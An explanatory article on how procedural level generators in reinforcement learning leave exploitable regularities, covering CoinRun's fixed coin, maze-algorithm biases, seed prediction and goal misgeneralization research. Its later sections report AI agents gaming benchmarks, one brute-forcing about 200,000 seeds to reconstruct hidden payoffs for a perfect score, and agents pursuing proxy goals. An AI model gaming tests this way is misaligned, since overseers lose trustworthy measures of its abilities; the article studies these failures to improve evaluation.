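# Exploitable regularities in procedural level generators for reinforcement learning

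## What is a procedural level generator, and what was it meant to prevent?

A procedural level generator is a program that builds new levels of a game or task from random numbers and fixed rules. A level is one instance, such as a single maze or platform course. The seed, the number that starts the random draw, determines which level the program builds. Researchers in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error, use generators to train and test agents on more levels than anyone could design by hand. *DiscoGen* (2026) gives the usual reason, which is that an agent trained on a few levels may fit only those, while one trained on a whole distribution of levels should learn to handle the distribution.

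A procedural level generator varies some properties of a level and holds others constant, and an agent can come to rely on the constant ones. The best-known case is CoinRun, a platform game that OpenAI built to test whether agents generalize. Its generator always puts the coin at the right-hand end of the level. Agents trained on it learn to run right, and they generally ignore the coin if someone moves it.

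### Reinforcement learning in brief

At each time step, an agent receives an observation, which in CoinRun is a 64×64-pixel colour image centred on its character. It then chooses an action, such as a step or a jump, and receives a reward, a number that the designer's rules assign to the result. An episode is one attempt at a level, and the return is the sum of its rewards, usually with later rewards counting slightly less. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions based on observations. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network computes the policy, and training adjusts the network's weights to increase the expected return.

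Most of the experiments below use an algorithm called Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which trains an actor and a critic together. The actor is the policy, which outputs a probability for each action. The critic estimates the return still to come from the current situation. After each batch of play, PPO compares what happened with what the critic predicted. It makes actions that turned out better than predicted more likely and actions that turned out worse less likely, and it limits how far the policy can shift in one update. CoinRun gives a reward only for collecting the coin, so the critic in effect estimates the chance that the agent will finish the level, discounted for the time it will take.

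### Agents that memorize

For years, researchers commonly tested a deep reinforcement learning agent on the same game levels it had trained on. OpenAI's *Quantifying generalization in reinforcement learning*, the post that announced CoinRun, likened this to testing on the training set in supervised learning. A high score in such a test can mean very little. *A Study on Overfitting in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues, 2018) cites Brute, an algorithm that searches for a good fixed sequence of button presses without using any information from the screen. In results from 2015, Brute beat the best learning method on 45 of 55 Atari games.

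Zhang and colleagues then measured how much a learning agent can memorize. Their agents moved through small grid mazes, collecting objects that gave positive reward and avoiding those that gave negative reward. They trained agents on 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 mazes and tested them on mazes not used in training. The best agents reached the maximum training score regardless of how many mazes they trained on, but their test scores differed widely, and those trained on only 10 mazes did badly in every test.

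In a second experiment, the experimenters flipped the sign of each object's reward in each training maze with probability one half. The maze's seed determined the flips, so each maze had the same rewards whenever it reappeared. The agent could no longer tell from an object's appearance whether to collect it. No agent can do well on new mazes under that rule, so a high training score can only come from memorizing the training mazes. With small training sets, the agents still scored close to the maximum. Even with 10,000 of the hardest mazes, they scored well above an untrained agent.

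*Illuminating Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning through Procedural Level Generation* (Justesen, Khalifa and colleagues, 2018) reports the same result in a more game-like setting. An agent trained on one human-designed level of a game modelled on *The Legend of Zelda* scored 6.97 out of a possible 8 on that level. Its average score was at most 0.51 on each of six other sets of test levels, and on four of those sets it did worse than an agent pressing buttons at random.

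The standard measure of memorization is the generalization gap, which *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) defines as the expected return on the training levels minus the expected return on the test levels. The gap needs to be read alongside the test score, because an agent that acts at random has a gap of about zero.

### CoinRun

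Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, designed CoinRun to measure this gap. The character starts at the far left of the level, and a single coin lies at the far right. Between them are stationary and moving obstacles, and touching one kills the character. Collecting the coin gives a fixed positive reward, the only reward in the game. The episode ends when the character dies or collects the coin, or after 1,000 time steps. An optimal agent needs between 50 and 500 steps.

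To build a level, the generator first draws a difficulty from 1 to 3, which influences how many sections the level has, how long and high each one is, and how often obstacles appear. There are 2<sup>32</sup> seeds, so an experimenter can fix a training set of any size and still have practically unlimited new levels for testing.

Cobbe and colleagues trained eight agents on fixed sets of 100 to 16,000 levels and a ninth on unlimited levels. Each agent trained for 256 million time steps, and they ran the whole experiment five times. They did this with two networks, the basic three-layer Nature-CNN and the deeper IMPALA-CNN. The table gives the percentage of levels completed for some of the training sets.

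| Training levels | Basic network, training levels | Basic network, unseen levels | Deeper network, training levels | Deeper network, unseen levels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 99.5 | 66.8 | 99.4 | 66.6 |
| 1,000 | 95.7 | 72.5 | 97.7 | 84.8 |
| 4,000 | 90.2 | 78.4 | 97.7 | 95.9 |
| 16,000 | 89.2 | 87.6 | 98.0 | 97.8 |
| Unlimited | 90.9 | 90.0 | 98.1 | 98.3 |

When trained on 100 levels, both networks complete nearly every training level and about two thirds of unseen levels. The basic network still has a small gap between training and unseen levels when trained on 16,000. The agents with the unlimited supply, which trained on about 2 million distinct levels roughly once each, have almost no gap.

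Longer training, around 2 billion time steps, makes the same curve steeper. Two agents trained on 100 CoinRun levels completed 62% and 64% of unseen levels. The figure rose to about 97% with 10,000 training levels and about 99% with 100,000, while the score on the training levels stayed above 99% throughout. The critic of an agent trained on only 100 levels also appears to have memorized them. Its estimate rises smoothly during the episode, which suggests that it has learned how many steps remain in each level, and it responds to background objects that have no effect on play.

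More levels still help in harder games. In *Stack more levels*, Arimura, Li and Togelius (2026) trained PPO agents on generated *Super Mario Bros.* levels and tested them on 1,000 unseen ones, counting a level as won if any of ten attempts succeeded. Going from 100 to 50,000 training levels raised the win rate from 9.1% to 64.8% for an agent rewarded only for progress and completion, and from 20.2% to 85.5% for one also rewarded for coins and power-ups. But the win rate of an agent with a bonus for killing enemies peaked at 82.3% with 10,000 levels and fell to 68.0% with 50,000. This may be because all the agents had the same training time, so they saw each level less often in the larger sets.

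### The Procgen Benchmark

One game provides little basis for general conclusions, and OpenAI followed CoinRun with the Procgen Benchmark, a suite of 16 games that includes CoinRun. *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2020) introduced the suite. In Maze, a mouse looks for a piece of cheese, and in Heist, a thief collects coloured keys to open the locks around a gem. All 16 games use the same 15 actions and the same image size, so one training program can run them all.

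The benchmark has two protocols. To measure how fast an agent learns, the experimenter trains and tests it on the full distribution of levels. To measure generalization, the experimenter trains it on a fixed set of levels and tests it on the full distribution, with no further learning. On the hard setting, the recommended training set is 500 levels and the usual training time is 200 million steps. The easy setting, for people with less computing power, uses 200 levels and 25 million steps.

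To put scores from different games on a common scale, the benchmark converts each return $R$ to $(R - R_{min})/(R_{max} - R_{min})$. $R_{min}$ is the return of a policy trained with its observations masked out. In CoinRun it is 5 out of a possible 10, so a blind agent collects the coin in about half of the levels.

Agents overfitted strongly to small training sets in almost all the games, and closing the gap between training and test performance took as many as 10,000 levels. The Procgen team also ran a version in which the levels always came in the same order, roughly as they do in an Atari game. In most games the agents became competent on the first several levels and seemed to be making progress, but shuffling the order revealed that they had learned almost nothing about the game in general.

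Researchers still use the generalization protocol. For example, the Procgen experiments in *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026) train agents on levels with seeds 0 to 199 and test them on unlimited levels from seed 200 upwards.

### What unseen levels cannot show

Some notation makes the limits of this test easier to see. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, write $\theta$ for a level and $\Lambda$ for the distribution from which the levels come. Under a reward function $R$, a policy $\pi$ has an expected return in each level,

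$$V^R(\pi;\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \cdots\right],$$

where $r_t$ is the reward that the agent receives under $R$ at step $t$, and $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Averaging over levels gives the expected return over the distribution,

$$V^R(\pi;\Lambda) = \mathbb{E}_{\theta \sim \Lambda}\left[V^R(\pi;\theta)\right].$$

Standard training is meant to find a policy that maximizes this second quantity, but with a fixed training set of $n$ levels, it can only maximize the average over those $n$. Testing the policy on newly drawn, unseen levels gives an estimate of $V^R(\pi;\Lambda)$. If that estimate is far below the training average, the policy has overfitted to its $n$ training levels.

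But the fresh draws come from the same $\Lambda$. A regularity is a property that holds in all or nearly all of a generator's levels although the task doesn't require it, like the coin's place at the far right. Let $\alpha$ be the probability that a level drawn from $\Lambda$ lacks the property. Take two policies that behave identically wherever the property holds, say one that heads for the coin and one that heads for the right-hand wall, and scale returns to lie between 0 and 1. The policies can only earn different returns in levels that lack the property, so

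$$\left|V^R(\pi_1;\Lambda) - V^R(\pi_2;\Lambda)\right| \le \alpha.$$

In CoinRun $\alpha$ is zero. Every seed puts the coin at the right, so the coin-seeker and the wall-seeker have exactly the same expected return, and a million more test levels would not distinguish them. A small positive $\alpha$ hardly helps. If one level in 10,000 broke the pattern, a test of 10,000 episodes would include no such level about 37% of the time, and a single such level would change the average score by at most 0.01 percentage points.

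Kirk and colleagues similarly write that training on all but a few seeds and testing on the rest does not measure generalization "beyond avoiding memorising". They also note that when the seed is the only input, a tester can choose how many levels to generate but can't request a level with the coin in the middle without going into the generator's code.

Testing a policy on levels from a different generator can reveal failures that don't show up on unseen levels from the generator it trained on. Jestel, Bach and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Specialization*, trained robot navigation policies in simulation on maps from four generators. The policy trained on open spaces with scattered obstacles reached its goal on 99.5% of unseen maps from its own generator. On another generator's mazes, it succeeded 3.3% of the time and crashed in nearly all the rest. Mazes are harder, which explains part of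 the drop, but the same network trained on mazes solved 75.1% of them, so difficulty can't account for most of it.

Justesen and colleagues had already seen something similar in 2018, which they described as overfitting "on a higher level" to the generator's distribution. Their best agent for a game modelled on *Frogger* won 57% of difficult generated levels and none of the human-designed ones. One of the human-designed levels has a river on the starting row, which the generator never produces. The other four are more like the generated levels, and the researchers could not say exactly why the agent failed on those too. Both results show that an agent can score well on unseen seeds and still fail almost completely just outside the generator's range, but neither shows which regularity was responsible.

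### Three failures that look alike

An agent that scores well in training and then does something useless may have failed in any of three ways, and each needs a different fix.

If an agent has memorized its training levels, its score drops on unseen levels from the same generator, and training on more levels fixes the problem. CoinRun and Procgen measure this failure well.

An agent that relies on a regularity shows no such drop between training and unseen levels, and training it on more levels from the same generator does not fix the problem. It can also look skilful while failing. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, use the term goal misgeneralization for an agent that keeps its skills in new conditions but pursues the wrong goal. They distinguish this from a failure of capability, in which the agent does nothing sensible. They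 count a varied training set among the preconditions for goal misgeneralization, because without one the agent never learns skills robust enough to carry over to new conditions.

The remaining possibility is that the designer wrote the wrong reward function. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) call it specification gaming when an agent does what the reward function rewards but not what the designer wanted. The agent may still earn high reward in new levels, but in a way the designer objects to, and the fix is to change the reward function.

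CoinRun does not belong under this last heading, because its reward function does not reward running past the coin. It would have done so if OpenAI had rewarded the agent for distance covered, as Arimura and colleagues partly do in Mario, and the fault would then lie in the reward function. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) notes that the agent receives the reward if and only if it collects the coin. An agent that runs past a coin in the middle of a level and on to the far wall earns nothing, so the reward function would have correctly penalized the habit, but the generator never produced a level with the coin in the middle.

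## What kinds of regularity does a generator leave behind?

A typical level generator draws random numbers, builds a layout, places the goal and other objects in it, and then renders the result. A regularity can enter at any of these steps. In CoinRun, it enters when the program places the coin, even though the terrain in front of the coin varies a great deal. Sorting regularities by step helps a designer find which part of the code to change. A generator can also be very random at one step and completely rigid at the next, as the following maze generator is.

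### A maze that needs no planning

The binary tree algorithm is one of the simplest ways to generate a maze. It starts with a grid of cells with walls between them all. For each cell, the program flips a coin and opens either its north wall or its east wall. Cells in the top row can only open east, and cells in the right-hand column can only open north. The cell in the north-east corner opens neither. Suppose the designer always puts the goal in that corner and starts the agent in the south-west corner.

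On a 10×10 grid, the program flips a coin for 81 cells, so it can build 2<sup>81</sup> (about 2.4 × 10<sup>24</sup>) different mazes. On average, 26 of the 100 cells are dead ends. The rule "go north if open, otherwise east" solves every one of these mazes, so an agent can solve them without planning, even though they look like a reasonable test of it.

To see why, number the columns $x$ and the rows $y$ from 1 to 10, starting in the south-west. The wall to the north of a cell opens only if that cell's own coin flip chose north, because the cell above never opens southward. The same holds for the wall to the east. Every cell except the goal therefore has exactly one of these two exits open, and the rule takes it. Each step reduces the remaining distance

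$$d = (10 - x) + (10 - y)$$

by one. In the south-west corner $d = 18$, so the agent reaches the goal in exactly 18 steps and never enters a dead end on the way. It doesn't even need to see the walls. If it pressed north or east at random, half of its presses would move it forward, and it would arrive after 36 presses on average.

Now suppose the designer places the goal uniformly at random among the 99 cells other than the start. An agent that still follows the rule walks through 18 of those cells on its way to the corner, whatever the maze looks like. It meets the goal with probability 18/99, or about 18%. This is its accidental success rate, meaning how often an agent that ignores the goal object reaches it anyway. For an $n \times n$ maze the rate is

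$$\frac{2(n-1)}{n^2-1} = \frac{2}{n+1},$$

which is a third for a 5×5 maze and about 8% for a 25×25 maze. A tester who moves the goal and sees 18% success in the 10×10 maze therefore has no evidence that the agent is looking for the goal at all.

The rule stops working if the designer switches to Kruskal's algorithm. That algorithm also starts with every wall in place, but it goes through the walls in random order and removes a wall only if no route yet connects the cells on either side, so it favours no direction. The rule can fail even on a 2×2 grid, where the algorithm keeps exactly one of the four inner walls, each with equal probability. If it keeps the wall between the north-west cell and the goal, the agent follows the rule north from the start and gets stuck, so the rule fails in one maze out of four. The binary tree algorithm never builds that maze, because its top row always opens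 east. In larger mazes the rule can only succeed if the single route from start to goal never turns south or west, which becomes less likely as the maze grows.

Kruskal's algorithm removes only the regularity in the layout. If the goal is always in the north-east corner, the agent has to learn to find a route, but it can still learn to find a route to the corner instead of to the goal.

### Habits of layout algorithms

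Other maze algorithms have biases of their own, most of them milder than that of the binary tree.

| Algorithm | How it builds a maze | What its mazes tend to share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sidewinder | Opens the whole top row, then gives each short passage below it one link upward | No dead ends on the way up |
| Depth-first search | Extends a path to a random unvisited neighbour and backtracks when stuck | Long corridors with few branches |
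| Prim's | Grows the maze from one cell by opening random walls at its edge | Short dead ends and an easy route back to the first cell |
| Kruskal's | Opens random walls between unconnected areas | Many short dead ends |
| Recursive division | Splits an open space with walls and leaves gaps in them | Long straight walls |
| Wilson's | Adds random walks after erasing their loops | No bias, since every maze is equally likely |

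Sampling uniformly from a class of levels removes biases within the class but leaves the properties that define it, which an agent may be able to exploit. For example, Wilson's algorithm draws uniformly from all "perfect" mazes, which have exactly one route between any two cells. An agent that follows the wall on one side of such a maze will eventually pass through every cell, so it can find a goal anywhere without remembering where it has been.

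Trained agents adapt to the layouts they are trained on. Jestel and colleagues trained a robot policy on mazes generated with Prim's algorithm, with a random fraction of the walls then removed to create some loops. This policy reached its goal on 84.6% of maps with scattered obstacles, while a policy trained on such maps almost never failed on them. The maze policy had learned a way of driving that suited corridors, and in the open it sometimes circled around the goal. On maps that another generator assembles from tiles, it reached the goal only 41.9% of the time, mostly failing because it ran out of time. Difficulty may explain some of the failures on the tile maps, but not those on the scattered-obstacle maps, which are the simplest of the four kinds in the study.

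### Where things go and how many there are

Procgen's generators usually choose object locations uniformly from the valid ones, with occasional constraints specific to a game, according to *Measuring Sample Efficiency and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks* (Mohanty, Kolobov and colleagues, 2021), a report on a competition that used the suite. The coin's position in CoinRun is one such constraint. Uniform choice can still produce a skew if the valid locations are unevenly distributed. For example, if a location is valid when it has floor, and the layout algorithm tends to leave more floor in the middle, goals will tend to be in the middle too.

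NetHack, a dungeon game from 1987, has a milder constraint. It builds a new dungeon of more than 50 levels for every game, but a landmark called the Oracle always appears between the fifth and ninth levels. *The NetHack Learning Environment* (Küttler, Nardelli and colleagues, 2020) turned the game into a test for reinforcement learning, and one of its tasks rewards the agent for finding the Oracle. An agent could skip much of the search by going straight down to the fifth level. The paper's agents were too weak to exploit this regularity. They rarely got past the first level in this task, and only one lucky episode ended at the Oracle.

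A generator can just as easily keep quantities constant. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (Samvelyan, 2024) describes MiniHack, a toolkit for building small tasks out of NetHack, and gives a sample script in the game's level-description language. The script picks lava, water or ice at random for its rivers and puts its monsters in random places, but it always creates two rivers and two monsters and turns 5% of the floor into trees. An agent trained on these levels could learn to stop watching for monsters after the second one. The script is only meant to illustrate the language, so it shows how easily a designer can fix a count without thinking about it, but not that an agent has exploited one.

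Some evidence about quantities comes from another NetHack task, in which the agent is rewarded for eating. Monks and tourists start with food in their packs, so they can earn reward by eating it all at once, at some risk of choking to death. Valkyries and wizards have to hunt. The agent survived for an average of 1,713 time steps as a valkyrie, 1,254 as a monk and 423 as a tourist, and Küttler and colleagues attribute this to the valkyrie's greater need to learn how to find food. This is a weak basis for a general rule, because the characters also differ in fighting ability, and the wizard, who also has to hunt, survived for only 1,181 steps. Langosco and colleagues tested a quantity more directly, using the ratio of keys to chests in a maze.

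### Clues on the screen

The drawing step can add clues that have nothing to do with how the game works. The standard example comes from *Sonic the Hedgehog*, which has a fixed set of levels rather than a procedural generator. In *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning*, Song, Jiang and colleagues (2019) trained agents on 47 Sonic levels, rewarding them for moving forward, and tested them on 11 others. Saliency maps, which show the parts of an image that most affect the agent's choices, highlighted the timer and scoreboard in the top-left corner, along with clouds and textures in the background.

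To check whether this mattered, they trained an agent that saw only the scoreboard. It reached a training reward of 5,000, the level at which they stopped training the ordinary agents. They also trained agents with a black rectangle over the scoreboard, which raised the average test reward from 1,052 to 1,141 with one network and from 1,130 to 1,250 with another. The standard deviation between runs was about 40. So the agents had been using the scoreboard, and this slightly reduced their reward on new levels.

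Song and colleagues call this observational overfitting. In their model, the true state of the game is $s$, and what the agent observes on level $\theta$ is

$$\phi_\theta(s) = h\big(f(s),\, g_\theta(s)\big).$$

Here $f$ draws the features that stay the same across levels, such as the character and the monsters, and $g_\theta$ draws the features that change with the level, such as the background texture. The function $h$ combines the two into one image.

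They then analyse a simple control problem in which the policy is just a matrix. The observation consists of two vectors, $W_c s$ and $W_\theta s$, where $W_c$ is the same on every level and $W_\theta$ is random for each level. Neither matrix loses any information, in the sense that $W_c^\top W_c = W_\theta^\top W_\theta = I$. If the best action is $Ps$, then the policy

$$a = \alpha P W_c^\top (W_c s) + (1-\alpha) P W_\theta^\top (W_\theta s) = Ps$$

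is optimal on level $\theta$ for every value of $\alpha$. An agent trained on that one level has no reason to prefer $\alpha = 1$, which uses only the stable features. On a new level $\theta'$, the second term becomes $(1-\alpha) P W_\theta^\top W_{\theta'} s$, which is generally wrong. For a one-step version of the problem, they prove that gradient descent cannot remove the part of the policy that depends on the training level. In experiments on the full problem, the generalization gap grew roughly with the square root of the number of irrelevant dimensions.

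Training on more levels counters this, because $g_\theta$ changes from level to level. But $f$ is the same on every level, and is assumed to contain only features that matter. A procedural generator can break that assumption. The wall at the end of a CoinRun level belongs to $f$, so extra levels don't help with it. Sonic's background may contain both kinds of clue. A particular cloud marks progress in only one level, while in any side-scrolling game the scenery moves backward as the player moves forward. An agent that relies on the cloud will do worse on unseen levels, but one that relies on the scenery's movement may not.

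### Levels built from their answers

Designers usually want every level to be solvable. An easy way to guarantee this is to start from the solved state and work backwards, but this can leave regularities in the levels. In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto marked squares. A generator can, for example, start with the boxes on their targets and play in reverse, pulling them away. If it makes $k$ reverse moves, the level has a solution of at most $k$ moves. If it stops right after a pull, the player also starts next to a box, and a solution begins by pushing that box. Moving the player to a random reachable square removes this second regularity, and walking back may add steps to the solution, but the level still never needs more pushes than the generator made pulls. These properties follow from the construction alone and don't show that agents learn to use them.

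A documented case comes from a different sort of task. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (Shao, Chen et al., 2026) audits tests for AI agents and lists "generator regularity" as one of the shortcuts, defined as predictable ordering, shapes, seeds or templates that let an agent infer something hidden. In one task, the agent receives a table of data and has to work out which variables cause which. The program that generates the data lists causes before their effects. An agent that assumed this ordering had to consider only earlier variables as possible causes, and its score rose from 0.018 to 0.639. Shuffling the variables before the agent sees them would remove the clue.

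Shao and colleagues built this case deliberately to show a kind of shortcut that seldom turns up in ordinary runs. When they audited 36 tasks from the AutoLab benchmark, they found shortcuts in 24, but only one of these came from the way the program generated the task. The agent's solution to that task was also consistent with honest work. The count may be low partly because such cases are hard to spot, since code that assumes an ordering looks like a sensible modelling choice.

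A generator can start from the solution without biasing the levels it produces. Wilson's algorithm can begin with a random walk from the maze's entrance to its exit, which fixes the solution before the rest of the maze exists, and every perfect maze is still equally likely.

### Predictable random numbers

Computers usually produce "random" numbers by applying a fixed formula to a seed, so the same seed always gives the same sequence. If an agent can work out the seed, it can predict the unseen parts of the level and the result of every future dice roll. The regularity is that in every level the first few random outcomes determine all the later ones, which is a pattern across levels rather than a feature of any single one.

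*SWAGGINZZZ* (Aransentin, Breggan and colleagues, 2019) describes a bot that won a game of NetHack on a public server by working out the game's random seed. NetHack's seed had 32 bits, which allows about 4.3 billion different games. The team played as a tourist, because tourists start with random amounts of gold and darts and various other random items. They simulated the start of every possible tourist game in advance and stored the results in a sorted table of about 100 gigabytes. They could then find the seed by looking up the starting items, which took at most 32 comparisons.

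From there the bot could predict the game and steer it. Walking into a wall used up a random number but no game time, so the bot could bump into a wall until the next numbers were favourable. It got 90 wishes from a fountain and finished the game in 2,087 turns, which took a little over seven minutes. The bot was a hand-written program with around 3,000 lines of if-statements, so its success proves that the regularity was exploitable but not that a learning agent would discover it.

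The server's operators had already tried to prevent this. According to NetHackWiki's *Random number generator*, the server once used the current time in seconds as the seed. After a player exploited this in 2009, the operators switched to an unpredictable seed from the operating system. They also added periodic reseeding, which replaces the seed during play so that a player can't collect enough outcomes to work it out. The bot won on the same server with a later version of the game, so these measures were either missing from that version or insufficient. Küttler and colleagues write that the bot's method no longer works in recent versions. They also forbid agents to manipulate the random numbers during testing, though they allow anything in training.

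Researchers can't make all seeds unpredictable, because they need to repeat experiments. The NetHack Learning Environment gives them more control over the seed than the original game does. This becomes a problem when the agent can also find or set the seed. In another of the probes by Shao and colleagues, an agent had to choose repeatedly between options with unknown payoffs, and the test program took its seed from a visible setting. One agent wrote the seed, 42, into its code. Another tried about 200,000 seeds until one reproduced the first round's data almost exactly, then reconstructed the hidden payoffs and chose the best option every time. The score rose from about 0.4 for a legitimate solution to a perfect 1.0.

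### Charting what a generator produces

Expressive range analysis, introduced by Gillian Smith and Jim Whitehead in 2010, is a standard way for game designers to look at a generator's output as a whole. The designer generates many levels, computes a few measures for each and plots them all as a heat map. For a platform game, Smith and Whitehead used linearity, which is how closely the level's profile follows a straight line, and leniency, which is how forgiving the level is of mistakes. If the levels cluster in one small area of the heat map, the generator mostly produces similar levels. An empty area shows a kind of level that it rarely or never produces.

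Such a chart can only reveal regularities in the properties the designer chose to measure. A chart of binary tree mazes by number of dead ends and longest corridor would show them spread out, with no sign that one rule solves them all. A chart of solution lengths would reveal a regularity, because every 10×10 maze would have a length of 18.

But even the right measure can vary while the regularity remains. If the generator also varies the size of the maze from 5×5 to 15×15, solution lengths range from 8 to 28, although the same rule still solves every maze. Similarly, the distance to the coin in CoinRun varies with the length of the level. In both cases, a relation between two things, such as the goal and the corner, stays constant, and a chart of how much each one varies does not show it.

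### Part of the task, or an accident?

Agents should learn some regularities. One setting of the tile-based generator that Jestel and colleagues used produces warehouse layouts. A robot that will only work in warehouses should exploit how they are laid out, but relying on those patterns is a fault in a robot sold as able to navigate anywhere. Likewise, the Oracle in NetHack is located between the fifth and ninth levels, and an agent that learns this gets better at the game. But a researcher who uses the Oracle task to measure how well agents explore unfamiliar places should treat this knowledge as a shortcut.

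A generator's code therefore doesn't show which regularities are accidents. Under a workable test from Shao and colleagues, a score supports a claim about an ability only if success requires that ability. They measure how much a shortcut inflates scores by taking an agent's score with the shortcut and subtracting the agent's score on the same task without it. The difference is 0.62 for the causal task and about 0.6 for the payoff task. By this test, the binary tree maze is no use for measuring planning, but it would work well for checking whether an agent can detect a wall and walk around it.

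A generator's intended use can also change after it is written. The coin's fixed position does no harm when researchers use CoinRun for its original purpose, measuring memorization, but it matters when people take a high score as evidence that the agent has learned to pursue the coin.

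## How was CoinRun's regularity found, and what happens when the coin is moved?

Cobbe and colleagues stated the coin's position in their 2018 CoinRun paper, and anyone who played a few levels would have noticed it. But the first published test of how a trained agent behaves when the coin is moved appears to date from 2021.

### Proposals for a test

The idea for such a test came from AI safety researchers. In *Concrete experiments in inner alignment*, Hubinger (2019) listed experiments on whether a trained system pursues the goal its training rewarded. One was to train an agent in an environment where several simple goals would explain the reward equally well, then test it in an environment where those goals lead to different behaviour.

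The true goal is what the designer rewards. A proxy goal is a different goal that earns almost the same reward on the training levels. A distinguishing level is one where pursuing the proxy goal earns clearly less than pursuing the true goal. Hubinger wanted to know which proxy goals agents tend to adopt, and whether an agent would pursue one competently in distinguishing levels.

In September 2019, Hubinger worked out one such experiment in more detail. An agent learns to reach the exit of small mazes, where a green arrow always marks the exit, and then enters a larger maze with the arrow somewhere else. The agent might get lost, find the exit or navigate skilfully to the arrow.

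Days later, Matthew Barnett proposed a maze with keys and chests, where opening a chest earns reward and uses up a key. In training, chests are plentiful and keys are scarce, so collecting every key is a good strategy. In the test, keys are plentiful and chests are scarce, so an agent that still collects every key wastes most of its time. Barnett also suggested comparing the trained agent with two hand-written agents, one that plays perfectly to collect keys and another that plays perfectly to open chests.

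Hubinger saw a possible weakness in experiments of this kind. If a designer deliberately makes two goals indistinguishable in training, it is not very surprising that the agent learns the wrong one. A demonstration would be more convincing in an environment where the goals overlap naturally. CoinRun comes closer to that than either maze, because OpenAI built it for another purpose, and its two goals coincide only because the coin is at the end of the level, where many platform games put the prize.

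Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding RL Vision*, examined a trained CoinRun agent using attribution, a method that estimates how much each object on the screen raises or lowers the critic's estimate. Coins usually raised it and enemies usually lowered it, but sometimes an object had the opposite effect from what the researchers expected. Their best guess was that this happened because some things in CoinRun always occur together, such as the coin and the long wall at the end of every level.

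Hilton and colleagues gave the example of a critic whose estimate should rise by 2 percentage points when the end of the level comes into view. The network could add 1 point for the coin and 1 for the wall, or it could add 3 for the coin and subtract 1 for the wall. The result is the same in every training level, which they gave as a reason to interpret attributions carefully. By the same arithmetic, the network could add 2 for the wall and nothing for the coin, and its estimate would not respond to a coin in the middle of a level.

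### Moving the coin

In 2021, the AI Safety Camp, a programme that brings people together for research projects, teamed Jack Koch and Lauro Langosco with three others. They set out to produce the demonstration that Hubinger and Barnett had sketched. In *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), they called what they found an objective robustness failure. By the time the work appeared at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2022, they had renamed it goal misgeneralization, a term Rohin Shah had suggested.

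The agent trained for 200 million time steps on 100,000 ordinary CoinRun levels, where the coin is always at the end. With that many levels, memorization is unlikely to explain its later behavior. In the test, it played newly generated levels with the coin at a random reachable position. The coin has to be reachable because passing a coin on an inaccessible ledge is no evidence about the agent's goal.

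The agent still avoided obstacles and enemies and reached the far end of the level, but it generally ignored the coin. Sometimes it ran into the coin by accident, but often it missed it, continued to the wall and earned no reward.

Koch and colleagues counted two kinds of failure in these levels. In a failure of capability, the agent dies or gets stuck, so it reaches neither the coin nor the end. In a failure of objective, it misses the coin but reaches the end. They compared these counts across agents trained with the coin placed randomly in between 0% and 10% of levels, and failures of objective became rarer as that percentage rose. In their conference slides, Langosco and colleagues illustrated a failure of capability with an agent whose view of the game they had corrupted by changing the contrast.

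Koch and colleagues borrow the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, under which a system has a goal if describing it as pursuing that goal helps to predict its behaviour. They don't assume that the network explicitly represents the far wall. In this sense, the agent's goal is to reach the right-hand end rather than to get the coin, because that description predicts where it goes when the coin has moved.

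The agent's training fits both goals equally well, so one can ask whether it made a mistake at all. Koch and colleagues acknowledge this and reply that this ambiguity is what makes the problem hard. They expect more complex tasks to contain similar proxies, but say their experiments only show that the failure can occur and do not prove that it will occur in tasks people care about.

The team also built versions of the two mazes. Their version of Hubinger's swaps the roles of object and place: the true goal is a piece of cheese, and the proxy is the top right-hand corner. They trained an agent with the cheese always in that corner. When they then put the cheese in random places, the agent ignored it and went to the corner.

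In Barnett's maze, an agent trained on levels with twice as many chests as keys was tested on levels with twice as many keys as chests. The agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless. Sometimes it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen, which only show how many keys it is carrying.

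### Coins collected by accident

The success rate on levels with a moved coin is easy to misread because an agent that crosses the whole level will reach some coins by accident. The success rate with a moved goal in the binary tree maze is similarly easy to misread.

Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, trained a standard agent on 100,000 levels for 200 million steps, as Langosco and colleagues had, then tested it on 50,000 new levels with the coin in random positions. It got the coin in 59.13% of them. From that figure alone, a reader might conclude that the agent usually goes for the coin.

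They compared it with a blind baseline, a policy that lacks the information the task supposedly requires. Theirs was a simple program that randomly cycled between three actions, namely moving right, jumping to the right, and moving right and down. It learned nothing and took no account of what was on the screen, and it still got the coin in 55.50% of levels. The trained agent's advantage amounts to only a small part of the levels that the baseline failed:

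$$\frac{59.13 - 55.50}{100 - 55.50} \approx 8.2\%.$$

The remaining gap of 3.63 percentage points is probably not due to luck in the choice of levels. If the baseline also played 50,000 levels, the standard error of the difference is about 0.3 points. But the trained agent has two advantages over the baseline. It can see the coin, and it can also avoid lava and monsters. Let $p$ be the trained agent's success rate, $p_{\text{inv}}$ the rate it would have if the coin were invisible, and $b$ the baseline's rate. Then

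$$p - b = (p - p_{\text{inv}}) + (p_{\text{inv}} - b).$$

The first term is the effect of seeing the coin, and the second is the effect of being better at getting through the level. Armstrong and colleagues measured only their sum. They think the second term could plausibly account for all of it, since an agent that stays alive and keeps moving will pass more coins.

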